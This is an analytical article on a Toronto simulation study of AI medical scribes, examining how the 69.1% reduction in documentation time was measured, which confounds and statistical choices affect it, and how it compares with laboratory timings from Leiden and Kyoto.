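# The Toronto simulation study of AI scribes and the 69% cut in documentation time

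## What AI scribes do and what the Toronto study reported

AI scribes are programs that record a medical visit, transcribe it and draft the clinical note for the clinician to check. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026) timed nine Ontario primary care physicians with and without a scribe. The visits took place in a laboratory at Women's College Hospital in Toronto, and members of the research team played the patients. Documentation took up 36.3% of the average visit when the physicians wrote their own notes and 11.2% when a scribe drafted them, a reduction of 69.1%, the figure reported in the news in September 2026.

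Visits did not become significantly shorter, probably in part because the study's "documentation time" includes only the time a physician spends typing, handwriting and pasting the note, not reading the scribe's draft. Visits averaged about 15.4 minutes without a scribe and 14.4 minutes with one, and a one-minute difference could easily be chance in a sample this small.

### Notes, charts and the time they take

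Physicians write notes for later use, often by someone else. The Toronto figure comes from an Ontario evaluation, the Centre for Digital Health Evaluation's *Clinical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Technology to Reduce Administrative Burden* (2024), which describes a medical note as a summary of one visit. The note covers the patient's health and concerns, the information that supports the treatment, and anything else a colleague would want to know. The Canadian Medical Association campaigns against paperwork but accepts that some of this work will always be necessary, since physicians have to document the care they give and incorporate specialists' results into the patient's plan. Physicians in Ontario must also write notes that satisfy the medical records policy of the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario, which regulates the profession.

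The usual format is the SOAP note, named after its four parts: Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan. One scripted patient in the Toronto study comes in with wrist pain after a diagnosis of osteoporosis. In a note on such a visit, the subjective part would contain what the patient says about the pain, and the objective part would contain what the physician finds on examining the wrist, along with any test results. The assessment would give the physician's judgement of what is wrong, and the plan would set out the next steps, perhaps an X-ray, a prescription or a follow-up appointment.

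The finished note goes into the electronic medical record (EMR), the computer system that holds the patient's chart, including past diagnoses, medications, allergies, immunization dates, laboratory results, and images. American sources mostly call it an electronic health record. The physicians in the study worked in a test version of OSCAR Pro, an EMR that many Ontario primary care practices use.

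Canadian surveys tend to ask physicians about administrative work as a whole, so it is hard to say how long they spend on notes alone. The Canadian Medical Association and the Canadian Federation of Independent Business (CFIB), a small-business lobby, ran the most recent large survey, which covered 1,924 physicians. Respondents reported spending an average of 9.1 hours a week on administration and thought 46% of that work did not require a physician, according to Doctors of BC, British Columbia's medical association. paNOW's *Sask. doctors losing more than 10 hours a week to paperwork* (2026) reported an Ontario average of about 10.7 hours, more than a fifth of the working week. Family physicians had more administrative work than other specialists, and CFIB's *Red tape steals a month of doctors’ time every year* (2026) lists electronic documentation among the most demanding tasks, along with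 insurance paperwork and referrals.

OntarioMD, an organisation that helps Ontario practices adopt digital tools, cites a much higher figure from a 2023 survey, in which the province's family doctors estimated that they spent 19 hours a week, or 40% of their time, on administrative work. The two surveys asked different groups of physicians, and both relied on the respondents' own estimates rather than timed observation or computer logs. Still, nobody in this literature disputes that the load is heavy. Rosemary Lall, a family physician in Scarborough, told Global News that by the summer of 2023 she had come to dread going to work, more because of the record-keeping after visits than because of the visits themselves.

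In *How AI is Helping with Physician Paperwork*, a memo for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank, Zhang (2026) argues that AI scribes save time on electronic documentation but do little for referrals, insurance forms and billing.

### From conversation to note

A visit with a scribe starts with consent. The software records a conversation about a patient's health and a private company processes the recording, so in Ontario the Personal Health Information Protection Act applies. In the provincial evaluation, most clinicians obtained verbal or written consent before using the scribe, and in some clinics the administrative staff asked before the patient saw the clinician. It is unclear how much patients take in at that moment. The Centre for Digital Health Evaluation interviewed only six patients, who said they were thinking more about their health problem than about the details of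 what they were agreeing to. Some wanted the clinician to ask at every visit. In *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) urge patients to refuse, partly for privacy reasons and partly because they doubt that a clinician's review guarantees an accurate note.

Once the patient agrees, a microphone on a computer, phone or tablet picks up the conversation. The scribe misses anything that nobody says aloud. A physician who presses on a patient's abdomen and finds it tender has to say so for the scribe to note it, and the same is true of the patient's expression or posture.

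Speech recognition software then turns the sound into a transcript. Clinicians in the Ontario evaluation found that the products had difficulty telling speakers apart when a caregiver or translator was present and handling conversations that moved between languages.

Next, a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, writes a note from the transcript. This step distinguishes a scribe from older dictation software. The model has to leave out the small talk, pick out what is medically relevant and put each item under the right heading. Patients do not talk in SOAP order, and somebody describing a cough may mention a drug allergy halfway through and return to the cough five minutes later. Clinicians told the evaluators that the drafts were less concise when a visit covered several problems, as one would expect if sorting is the difficult part. Many products can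 also draft a referral letter or a patient handout from the same conversation. In the Toronto simulations, the note took a little under half a minute to appear, on average.

The physician then reads the draft, corrects it and saves it in the EMR. The three products in the Toronto study ran in a web browser, two as separate applications and one as an extension. None connected to the EMR, so the physicians had to copy the note and paste it in. Some edited it before pasting and some afterwards.

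So the physician checks a note instead of writing one, and does this after the conversation, whereas much of the typing used to happen during it. For many physicians this is the main attraction. In the University of Ottawa's *AI Scribes Cut Documentation Time, Helping Doctors Stay Present and Engaged*, the physician Venkatesh Thiruganasambandamoorthy says that before AI scribes he had to choose between taking copious notes and giving the patient his full attention.

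### A 2024 result in the news of 2026

The simulations were one part of a larger provincial project. The Ontario Ministry of Health asked OntarioMD, a subsidiary of the Ontario Medical Association, to find out whether AI scribes could reduce paperwork in primary care. OntarioMD commissioned the clinical evaluation from the Centre for Digital Health Evaluation, a group at Women's College Hospital, and the ministry paid for it through the agency Ontario Health. The acknowledgements give the purpose as "to identify, refine, and validate the value proposition" of the technology. This wording suggests that whoever wrote it already expected the technology to have value, which is relevant when reading the results but does not make the stopwatch figures wrong.

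In the laboratory, the project team compared six scribe products, and the physicians in the simulated visits used three of them. More than 150 family physicians and nurse practitioners also used a scribe in their own practices between March and July 2024 and answered surveys before and after.

The evaluation report, dated 31 July 2024, already gives the laboratory result as a 69.5% reduction. The later paper gives 69.1% because of a different calculation, not new data. Both documents give the same average typing time without a scribe, 328.6 seconds, and their averages with a scribe differ by only a tenth of a second. The report's 69.5% is the drop in seconds, from 328.6 to 100.3. Comparing the shares of the visit spent typing, 36.3% without a scribe and 11.2% with one, gives the paper's 69.1%.

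The report suggested that its measurements "likely underestimate the benefits" because most of the physicians were new to the software. In the paper, however, Murray and colleagues wrote that six of the nine had used an AI scribe before. Both statements can be true if that earlier experience was short, but it still makes the argument for an underestimate look weaker.

The first publicity, in September 2024, led with doctors' own reports rather than the laboratory figure. OntarioMD's *AI scribes show promising results in helping family doctors and nurse practitioners* (2024) announced that family doctors reported spending 70% to 90% less time on paperwork. The full release, which Canadian Healthcare Technology published as *AI scribes show promising results in Ontario study* (2024), also put the saving at three to four hours a week. Both claims can be true only if "paperwork" had taken about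 four or five hours a week. Clinicians in the field evaluation had reported over 14 hours of administrative work a week before they got a scribe and about three fewer afterwards, a fall of less than a quarter. The release presumably meant note-writing alone, but it does not define the word. In the same release, the head of the Ontario Medical Association called for giving scribes to every doctor in the province.

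The paper appeared in the journal *JAMIA Open* on 7 July 2026, almost two years after the report. Its first author, LaShawn Murray, is a PhD student in mechanical and industrial engineering at the University of Toronto who has studied AI scribes since 2023. The last author, Enid Montague, is a professor of industrial engineering there. The clinical side of the project came from Women's College Hospital, where Onil Bhattacharyya and Payal Agarwal, both physicians, worked on it. Bhattacharyya is a senior scientist at the hospital and directs the institute that houses the evaluation group. All nine authors had been on the 2024 evaluation team.

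The researchers wanted evidence from Ontario for two reasons. Murray told the university's engineering news site that the early studies came from large American hospital systems, and Ontario physicians work under different privacy rules, which could affect how scribes fit into a practice. Younan (2026) reports both points in *U of T research finds AI scribes save doctors' time*. The team's literature search supports the first point. Of 51 publications on scribes and related automation in primary care, 43 came from the United States and three from Canada. The privacy argument seems to apply more to the field evaluation than to the simulations, where colleagues played the patients from a script and no real health information was involved.

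A better argument for the simulations is that they timed documentation with cameras and a screen recording instead of relying on anyone's memory. The College of Family Physicians of Canada's *Leveraging AI Scribes to Support Family Doctors* notes that most research on AI in this area took place outside family practice and that the primary care data are largely self-reported. The laboratory study had only nine physicians, but it provides direct measurements that a survey of 150 could not.

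Younan's article, published on 2 September 2026, gives the 69.1% figure in its opening sentence and states there that the appointments were simulated. Its headline, that AI scribes "save doctors' time", is less precise, because the visits did not get significantly shorter. The University of Toronto's main news site published a version on 22 September titled *AI scribes could reduce physicians' administrative burden, help ease burnout*. The paper contains no measurement of burnout. The physicians completed a usability survey and an interview after the simulations, but the published results cover only time. The connection to burnout rests on other research that links it to administrative work.

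Both articles also describe scribes' notes as "regulatory-compliant". In the study, the research team set the software to write in SOAP format, which meets the Ontario regulator's requirements. Murray and colleagues leave the separate question of whether the notes were accurate and complete to a later publication.

Murray was most interested in how scribes affected physicians' thinking, which the 69% figure does not measure. She told Younan that typing up the chart during the appointment seemed to prompt physicians to think and ask further questions, and that when the scribe took over the typing, some of them used scratch pads to remember their follow-up questions. She also hoped that scribes would reduce charting after hours or days later, but the simulations could not test that because each physician had to finish one note before seeing the next patient.

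The results that reached readers in September 2026 therefore came from software dating from 2024 or earlier. At that time very few scribes connected to the EMRs that Ontario practices commonly use, and the evaluators warned that their findings might not reflect later updates to the language models. Use has grown a great deal since. Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded organisation that promotes digital health, enrolled 12,019 primary care clinicians in its national scribe programme between June 2025 and February 2026. In the CFIB survey published in January 2026, 28% of physicians said they were using at least one AI scribe.

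## How the simulated visits were run and what the 69.1% counts

Murray and colleagues ran the visits in the Virtual Care Lab, a room at Women's College Hospital where researchers test digital health tools under realistic conditions. They furnished it as a primary care office with an examination bed, a seating area and a workstation with a laptop. Each of the nine physicians came for one 90-minute session and saw four patients, writing the notes unaided for two and using an AI scribe for the other two. That made 36 visits, 18 with a scribe and 18 without. Based on the published averages, each physician's four visits took about an hour, which left half an hour for the usability survey and the interview.

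### The room and the recordings

Four cameras filmed each visit. One hung from the ceiling and showed the whole room, another pointed at the laptop keyboard, a third stood on a tripod for a closer view of the physician and patient, and the laptop's camera filmed the physician. Microsoft Teams recorded the screen, and the researchers synchronised all the recordings into a single video with several panels.

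No single view would have been enough, because a ceiling camera can show a physician sitting at the laptop but not whether she is typing, scrolling through the chart or waiting for the software. The keyboard camera shows the typing but not the screen.

The laptop ran the test version of OSCAR Pro. The team gave each patient a chart with very little history and told the physicians to treat every visit as a new patient's intake appointment. Physicians who did not know OSCAR Pro got a demonstration first. The test version lacked "dot phrases" and auto text, shortcuts that insert stock wording after a few keystrokes, so physicians who rely on them at work may have typed more than usual in the visits without a scribe.

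### Four patients in a fixed order

The patients were standardized patients, people who play a patient from a fixed script so that different physicians face the same case. With help from practising family physicians, the team adapted the scripts from material that the College of Family Physicians of Canada provides for its certification examination. Kennedy Jones is the patient with osteoporosis and wrist pain. Bill Snook has acid reflux symptoms and a gambling addiction. Helen Pereira has severe anxiety, is losing sleep, and insists on a drug she has taken for it before. John Doe had a heart attack three months ago and has since learned he has high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes.

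Two of the cases counted as simple and two as complex. Before starting, the physicians received a list with each patient's name, date of birth, appointment time and reason for coming.

Every session followed the same order:

1. a simple case without a scribe
2. a simple case with a scribe
3. a complex case without a scribe
4. a complex case with a scribe

The patients also came in the same order each time, so each physician saw one simple and one complex case in each condition, but no physician saw the same case in both.

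The three scribes were among six products the team had compared in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025). Each session used two of the three, one for the simple cases and one for the complex cases. The vendors supplied premium accounts and training material. The team entered appointments in advance for the two products that ran as separate browser applications, so that physicians would find the next patient already listed, as on an ordinary clinic day.

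A scribe was running in all four visits. In the two that count as "without a scribe", it recorded in the background while the physician typed the note. This was sensible because only who wrote the note changed between the two conditions. It also gave the team a physician's note and a machine's draft of the same conversation, which should be useful for the later publication on note quality.

Physicians received different instructions in the two conditions, and this affects the results. Without a scribe, they could type during the conversation, after it, or both, as they would at work. With a scribe, the team told them to leave the documentation to the software, review the draft after the conversation, paste it into the EMR and make any edits they thought necessary. They could still jot down reminders by hand. In both conditions, the visit ended when the physician saved a SOAP note in the patient's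 chart.

Four of the nine physicians came through existing contacts of the evaluation team, OntarioMD and the health ministry. The team chose the other five by purposive sampling, deliberately picking from the clinicians who had received a scribe in the provincial evaluation to get a mix of practices and patients. Five of the nine had practised for more than ten years. One worked alone, three worked in hospital or academic settings, and the rest worked in groups or teams. Six said a significant proportion of their patients came from underserved communities, and three of those six worked mainly in a language other than English.

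### Turning video into seconds

Members of the evaluation team then watched the recordings in Observer XT, a program for coding behaviour on video. A coder marks the second a behaviour starts and the second it stops, and the program adds up the durations. The team used separate codes for typing during the conversation, typing after it, scrolling, handwriting, and copying and pasting the scribe's note. Coders also marked how long the scribe took to generate its draft, and when the visit began and ended.

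The team calculated its totals from these codes. Documentation time covers only typing, handwriting and pasting, while post-conversation time runs from the end of the conversation until the physician saves the note, whatever they do in between.

An invented example shows how much post-conversation time and documentation time can differ. Suppose the physician waits 30 seconds for the draft after the conversation ends. She reads the top of it for 40 seconds without touching the laptop, scrolls through the rest for 20 seconds, types corrections for 60 seconds, and takes one second to paste the note before saving it. Her post-conversation time is 151 seconds and her documentation time is 61 seconds. The silent reading has no code of its own, and the scrolling is coded as "computer navigation", which is not part of documentation time.

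Two researchers coded each visit, and the program compared their timelines using Cohen's kappa. Kappa measures how often two observers agree, with a correction for the agreement they would reach by luck. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, a study of human tumours that uses the same statistic, describes it as the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the highest possible agreement minus the chance agreement:

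κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

A kappa of 0 means that the observers did no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they agreed completely.

The team set its threshold for kappa at 0.90. Suppose two coders each mark 35% of a visit as typing, which is close to the real share in the visits without a scribe. If they placed their marks at random, they would both mark typing in 12.25% of the seconds (0.35 × 0.35) and both leave it unmarked in 42.25% (0.65 × 0.65), so they would agree 54.5% of the time. A kappa of 0.90 means their actual agreement is nine-tenths of the way from 54.5% to 100%, or about 95.5%. In a 923-second visit, they would disagree on roughly 42 seconds.

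This is a demanding standard. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study, uses a well-known scale on which anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect", although it describes the categories as arbitrary. The Toronto team also required 90% raw agreement, but in the example above that would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.78, so the kappa rule is harder to meet. When a visit fell short, the team rewatched the video together and checked it against the coding scheme. Murray and colleagues report the threshold but not the coders' scores.

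The rule applied to whole visits, so it is a better check on the coding of typing, which fills a large part of a visit, than of rare behaviours. Scrolling, for example, took up 1.2% of the average visit without a scribe. A coder who missed all of it would still agree with a careful colleague about scrolling in 98.8% of the seconds, though the kappa for scrolling alone would be zero.

High agreement between coders is also not evidence that the categories are the right ones. Two coders can agree perfectly that a physician reading a draft is not typing, but her reading time will still be missing from the documentation time.

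### The results

The table gives Murray and colleagues' published averages, in seconds per visit. P is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the scribe had no effect, and the team counted P values below .05 as statistically significant.

| Measure | Without a scribe | With a scribe | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing during the conversation | 194.0 | none | – |
| Typing after the conversation | 134.6 | 98.6 | .29 |
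| Handwriting | none | 1.7 | – |
| Documentation time | 328.6 | 100.4 | < .001 |
| Scrolling | 10.2 | 40.3 | < .001 |
| Note generation by the scribe | – | 28.7 | – |
| Post-conversation time | 155.2 | 209.3 | .06 |
| Total encounter time | 922.8 | 861.0 | .44 |

The table omits copying and pasting because it took almost no time, 0.0 seconds according to the Centre for Digital Health Evaluation's 2024 report. Documentation time in this experiment is therefore typing time plus a second or two of handwriting.

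Documentation time fell by 228 seconds, and 194 of those seconds (85%) were typing that physicians without a scribe did while the patient was talking to them. Typing after the conversation fell by only 36 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians with a scribe still typed for more than a minute and a half per visit, so they were evidently doing more than correcting the odd word in the drafts.

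The physicians did no typing during the conversation partly because the team had asked them to leave the note to the scribe until the patient had finished. It is still informative that they managed this. The Centre for Digital Health Evaluation reports 0.0 seconds of typing, with no spread, so it appears that nobody typed during any of the 18 conversations.

Without a scribe, the time physicians spent typing during the conversation had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the visits vary around their average) of 105.5 seconds, and the time they spent typing afterwards had one of 106.5 seconds. The total had a smaller standard deviation, 90.5 seconds, which is possible only if visits with more typing during the conversation tended to have less afterwards. The three published figures imply a correlation of about −0.64 between the two. So the physicians seem to have had a roughly similar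 amount to type and to have differed mainly in when they typed it. A scribe would change the conversation much more for a physician who types throughout than for one who listens first and writes later.

### Several ways to calculate the saving

Murray and colleagues expressed each physician's times as a percentage of that physician's average visit, then averaged across the nine physicians to get the shares of 36.3% and 11.2% behind the headline figure. They preferred percentages because physicians differ in how they practise and talk, and patients differ too, so the same number of seconds can be a much larger share of one visit than of another.

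The 69.1% figure does not depend much on the method of averaging. Measured in seconds, the reduction is 69.4%. Dividing the average documentation time by the average visit length, rather than calculating a percentage for each physician first, gives shares of 35.6% and 11.7%, a reduction of about 67%.

It depends much more on which activities count. Murray and colleagues do not report the following three figures, which are calculated from their published averages. A proper margin of error for the first two would require the data for individual visits, which the team offers to share on reasonable request.

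If documentation also includes scrolling and the wait for the draft, the total is 338.8 seconds without a scribe (328.6 + 10.2) and 169.4 seconds with one (100.4 + 40.3 + 28.7), a reduction of 50%. The coded behaviours may overlap, for instance if a physician scrolled through the chart while the scribe was generating its draft. In that case the sum counts some seconds twice, and the real saving is a little larger. It is also debatable whether the wait should count, since in a real clinic a physician might use that half minute to wash her hands or walk the patient to the door, which would be odd to call paperwork. Leaving out the wait but keeping the scrolling gives a reduction of about 58%.

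That calculation still leaves out silent reading, which has no code. The only way to include it is to count all the time after the conversation, assuming that a physician who has finished talking to the patient and has not yet saved the note is working on the note. Adding the typing done during the conversation gives 349.2 seconds without a scribe (194.0 + 155.2) and 209.3 seconds with one, a reduction of 40%. The two parts don't overlap, since one ends when the other begins. The figure probably includes a few idle seconds, and it leaves out any reading of the chart while the patient was still talking. It still seems the best available estimate of how much less of the physician's time the note takes, which is what most readers would want to know. The 69.1% is closer to a measure of how much less the physician types.

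The length of the whole visit, the measure that matters for how many patients a clinic can see, fell 6.7%, from 922.8 to 861.0 seconds. This difference is not statistically significant.

The gap between these figures is large enough to matter in practice. When the Centre for Digital Health Evaluation estimated the benefit of an appointment-reminder tool, it assumed a clinician sees 25 patients a day. Over 25 visits like the simulated ones, documentation time would fall by about 95 minutes, and all time spent after the conversation would fall by 58 minutes. The clinic day would end about 26 minutes earlier, if the difference in visit length is real at all, so a practice that planned on 95 free minutes would gain less than it expected. These figures are only illustrations, since few physicians see 25 new patients in a day.

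### Where the time went

The conversation itself, calculated as total time minus post-conversation time, averaged 768 seconds without a scribe and 652 seconds with one, a difference of nearly two minutes. The work afterwards took 54 seconds longer with a scribe, so the net saving was about one minute.

Removing 194 seconds of typing shortened the conversation by only 116 seconds. This must be partly because typing and talking overlap. A physician can type "pain worse at night" while the patient is describing it, and taking away the keyboard does not make the patient describe it any faster. Physicians may also have used some of the freed time to talk or examine. The part of the conversation in which they were not typing grew by 78 seconds, from 574 to 652. Their attention to the patient may not have grown by the same amount, since some people listen well while typing and the cases in the two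 conditions were different. But the increase fits the account in Younan's article that physicians with a scribe interrupted the visit less often to turn to the computer.

Typing took up 87% of the time after the conversation without a scribe, but less than half with one. The post-conversation time not spent typing grew from about 21 seconds to 111. Waiting for the draft accounts for 29 of those 111 seconds, and scrolling accounts for at most 40 more, since some of it may have happened earlier in the visit. The remaining time, at least 42 seconds, was not coded as any activity. Silent reading seems the most likely explanation, and Murray and colleagues also suggest that reviewing and editing the draft explains the longer post-conversation time.

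The evidence for this shift is stronger for scrolling than for time. The fourfold increase in scrolling is well beyond what chance would produce. The increase in total post-conversation time has a P value of .06, which narrowly misses the team's threshold for significance. That time also varied widely between visits, with an average of 209 seconds and a standard deviation of 124, so some physicians must have approved their drafts quickly while others spent several minutes on them.

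It is hard to tell how much of this time practice or better software would eliminate. A faster product would shorten the wait, and a scribe that writes directly into the EMR would save the physician from moving between windows. But the physician would still need to read the drafts, because they contain errors and leave things out. Skipping that step would improve the figures in the table but put patients at risk.

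### Scratch pads and the thinking that goes with typing

Murray saw that charting prompted questions, and some physicians started using scratch pads when they had a scribe. Both observations suggest that typing during a visit does more than produce a note.

A physician who types up the history during a visit may notice what is missing from it. If she has recorded the reflux symptoms but nothing about alcohol or other medication, she can see the omission while the patient is still there to ask. With a scribe, she sees the written history only after the conversation, when a forgotten question means calling the patient back. A scratch pad could restore some of that help, though she would have to do a little writing.

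The published results neither confirm nor contradict this, because the coding scheme covered physicians' use of keyboard, screen and pen, not what they asked. Murray watched the visits closely, so the remark deserves attention, but it is not a count. Researchers could use the recordings of the 36 conversations to compare the number of follow-up questions with and without a scribe, although the different cases would complicate the comparison.

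Interviews from the provincial evaluation suggest the opposite. The Centre for Digital Health Evaluation reported that patients noticed their clinician asking more questions about their well-being when using a scribe, and clinicians said that concentrating on the conversation made it easier to take a full history and make a diagnosis. Neither the six patients nor the clinicians were counting questions. Both accounts could also be true, because a physician who is not typing may ask more about how the patient is coping and still forget to ask about a drug interaction.

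In visits with a scribe, the coders measured an average of only 1.7 seconds of handwriting, or about 31 seconds in total over 18 visits. The standard deviation was 7.3 seconds, about the largest possible for 18 visits with that average, which implies that nearly all the handwriting took place in one visit.

This is hard to reconcile with the fact that several physicians started using scratch pads. Perhaps the coders counted handwriting only when it contributed to the note and left out reminders that the physician threw away. Some jottings may have been too short to register, since a single word takes about a second. Murray may also have been thinking of other sessions from the larger project. The handwriting has almost no effect on the headline figure, because typing alone fell by 70.0%, compared with 69.4% for documentation time as a whole. The cameras would not have recorded any follow-up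 questions that physicians kept in their heads.

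## How far the experiment supports the claim, and what other laboratory tests found

The two sets of visits differed in more than the use of a scribe. Every physician went through the session in the same order, and each visit with a scribe came after one without and involved a different patient. Some of the drop in typing could therefore have come from easier cases, or from physicians getting used to an unfamiliar room and EMR.

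### The fixed order

If the patients appeared in the order in which Murray and colleagues list them, every physician typed the notes for wrist pain and severe anxiety by hand and had a scribe for acid reflux and the heart attack. If the anxious patient, who insists on a particular drug, needs a longer note than the man recovering from a heart attack, part of the measured saving would be due to the patients, and nobody could separate that part from the scribe's effect using these data. Recruiting more physicians would not help, because they would all have met the same four patients under the same conditions.

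The usual way to control for order effects is to reverse the order of the conditions for half of the participants. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, an observational study of real clinics in Singapore, also had nine clinicians. Four of them began with a scribe and five without.

Differences between the patient cases seem unlikely to explain the whole reduction in documentation time. Each condition in the Toronto study had one simple and one complex case, and practising physicians helped to judge the complexity. To account for the whole gap, the two patients in the visits without a scribe would have to need more than three times as much typing as the other two. A smaller imbalance seems plausible. Conversations in the visits with a scribe were about 15% shorter. If this was only because those patients had less to discuss, and if typing time grows in proportion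 to conversation length, typing their notes by hand would have taken about 279 seconds instead of 329. The saving would then be 64%, not 69%.

Practice is harder to dismiss, because another experiment measured its effect. In *Impact of a Digital Scribe System on Clinical Documentation Time and Quality* (Van Buchem, Kant and colleagues, 2024), medical students in Leiden summarised recorded mock consultations. They wrote four summaries unaided, edited eight drafts from a scribe, then wrote four more unaided. Their median time for an unaided summary fell from 246 seconds in the first batch to 188 in the last, with no difference in quality scores. Editing a draft took a median of 152 seconds, 38% less than the first unaided batch and 19% less than the last. If the experiment had stopped after the scribe drafts, it would have shown twice the saving that the students' more practised work suggests.

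The Toronto study's visit order is less vulnerable to practice effects, since it alternated between the conditions and the scribe visits came only one place later on average. Even if the physicians' unaided charting would have sped up by as much as the students' did, about 24%, documentation without a scribe would have taken 251 seconds and the saving would still be 60%. The real effect of practice is probably smaller, because physicians write notes for a living and the third visit already benefited from the two before it. The scribe visits also involved some unfamiliarity, because each physician used each scribe product only once in the session.

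The finding of a large fall in typing still stands despite both objections, but the smaller differences are less reliable. Visits with a scribe were 62 seconds shorter, and post-conversation time was 54 seconds longer. One extra symptom in a patient's script could easily add a minute, so the experiment gives little guidance on whether scribes shorten visits.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that features of the individual cases or the particular scribe may have contributed to the time saved. The physicians used one product for simple cases and another for complex ones, so the type of case and the product changed together.

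### The statistical test

Murray and colleagues describe their test as a one-sided independent-samples t-test on the percentages of the visit. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, an estimate of how much that difference would vary if researchers repeated the experiment with new samples. For two independent groups,

t = (difference between the averages) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

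where s is the standard deviation in each group and n is the number of observations. With 18 visits per condition, the published figures for documentation time give

t = (36.3 − 11.2) ÷ √(6.6²/18 + 6.0²/18) ≈ 12

In a sample of this size, a t of about 2 is enough for statistical significance.

The methods describe a one-sided test, but the published P values appear to come from an ordinary two-sided test. A one-sided test looks for a difference in one direction only, here presumably a reduction. It halves the P value of a result in the expected direction and cannot detect an effect in the other direction, so it would be an awkward choice for post-conversation time, which went up. Recalculating the P value for visit length from the published averages and standard deviations gives .44 for a two-sided test, matching the published value, and .22 for a one-sided test. The P values for typing after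 the conversation and for post-conversation time also fit a two-sided test. The description in the methods is probably a slip, and the reported results are more cautious than it implies.

The use of an independent-samples test is a bigger problem. The test is meant for unrelated observations, but nine physicians conducted the 36 visits. If one physician types for 400 seconds without a scribe and 170 with one, and another types for 250 seconds without and 20 with, each saves 230 seconds. An independent-samples test compares the two averages against the wide spread between physicians who chart slowly and those who chart quickly. A paired test uses each physician's own difference, so the differences between physicians drop out. Researchers who want to use every visit can instead fit a mixed model, which accounts for which physician conducted each visit.

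Whether an analysis accounts for repeated documents from the same physician can change its conclusion. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomly assigned physicians in the eye department at Kyoto University Hospital either to edit drafts from a language model or to write the same documents themselves. Seventeen completed the task, each producing six discharge summaries and six referrals from simulated patient records. The summaries took 59 seconds less with a draft. This difference had a P value of .18 in the mixed model, but the value fell to .047, just below the usual .05 threshold, when the team ignored that each physician had written six summaries.

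In Toronto the error probably had the opposite effect, making the evidence look weaker than it was. Each Kyoto physician worked in only one condition, so one slow writer could worsen a whole group's result. The Toronto physicians worked in both conditions, but the analysis ignored this pairing. A paired test would give its weakest result if the physicians who typed the most without a scribe typed the least with one. Even then, the published standard deviations imply a P value below .001 for the nine differences in documentation time.

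Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the fall in typing, but it could explain the difference in visit length. Based on the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 223 seconds shorter with a scribe to 99 seconds longer. A paired analysis might narrow that range, but it could not correct for differences between the cases, because each patient appeared in only one condition.

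### The physicians, the patients and the task

Nearly 1,000 Ontario clinicians expressed interest in the provincial evaluation. OntarioMD and its project partner, the eHealth Centre of Excellence, selected more than 150 of them to match the province's clinicians in characteristics such as practice type and years of experience. But the Centre for Digital Health Evaluation warned that the volunteers were already looking for ways to reduce their paperwork and were more receptive to the technology. Five of the nine physicians in the laboratory study came from this group, and the other four came through professional contacts. Enthusiasts may make fewer changes to a draft than sceptics, which would increase the time saved.

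How the physicians were recruited may also explain why the paper counts six of the nine as having used a scribe before, while the Centre's report calls most of them new users. The five from the provincial evaluation may have had a few weeks' or months' practice before their session, and a physician with that much practice could reasonably count as experienced in one document and new in the other.

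Members of the evaluation team, who knew what the study was about, played the patients. People working from a script tend to take turns and finish their sentences, which makes a recording easier to transcribe and a draft quicker to correct. This probably favoured the scribes too. Simulations can be more realistic. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, a test at the American Veterans Health Administration's simulation center, added translators, family members and noisy interruptions, but it assessed the quality of notes, not the time they took.

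The study treated every patient as new, which probably also increased the time saved. A first visit needs a full history, which requires a lot of typing, while a follow-up for a stable condition may need only a few lines. A good note on a long-standing patient also draws on old results and earlier decisions in the chart. The scribes in the study had no connection to the EMR, so the physician would have to add that material.

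The experiment also overstates the saving for physicians who rely on text shortcuts, because the shortcuts were missing. A fair comparison for them would be between a scribe and their own shortcuts. Murray and colleagues do not know how many physicians rely on them.

The experiment required physicians to finish each note before seeing the next patient, which may have understated how useful the scribes are to some physicians. Clinicians in the provincial evaluation described completing notes weeks or months after the visit. Writing a note from memory is likely to take longer than writing it immediately, and may produce a worse note. A scribe could therefore save these physicians more time than it saved anyone in the laboratory. The rule makes little difference for physicians who already type most of the note during the visit.

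The lack of a connection to the EMR also put the scribes at a disadvantage, but it would have lengthened post-conversation time and barely changed the 69% figure.

The experiment left out referrals, billing and prescriptions. This does not distort its measurement of note-writing, but a physician who spends evenings on other paperwork would get little of the 69% time saving.

The effect of the cameras is harder to guess. A physician who knows that researchers are recording her keyboard may write a fuller note than usual, which would increase the saving, or check the scribe's draft more carefully, which would reduce it.

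Together, these conditions seem more likely to have increased the saving than reduced it. None of their effects has been measured, so there is no sound way to correct the 69.1% figure.

### Other laboratory timings

Other laboratory experiments also found savings from scribes, mostly smaller ones, though they timed different things.

The Leiden students worked from 27 recordings of physicians talking to people who played patients, mostly with chest pain. They took notes on paper while listening and started the clock when the recording ended. The median time per summary was 202 seconds when they wrote unaided and 152 seconds, or 25% less, when they edited a draft from Autoscriber, a Dutch scribe. The abstract mistakenly gives 186 seconds for the edited drafts, which is the median for all summaries, with and without the scribe. *Validating Digital Scribes*, a later review, repeats the 186-second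 figure and reports a saving of 8%.

The 25% is more comparable to the 40% reduction in all work on the note in Toronto than to the 69.1%, because the students' time included reading the draft. Of the 18 students who finished the study, five took longer to edit drafts than to write summaries themselves, though none of those differences was statistically significant. Three were significantly faster with the drafts. Some of the researchers worked for Autoscriber's maker, and the product's models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old.

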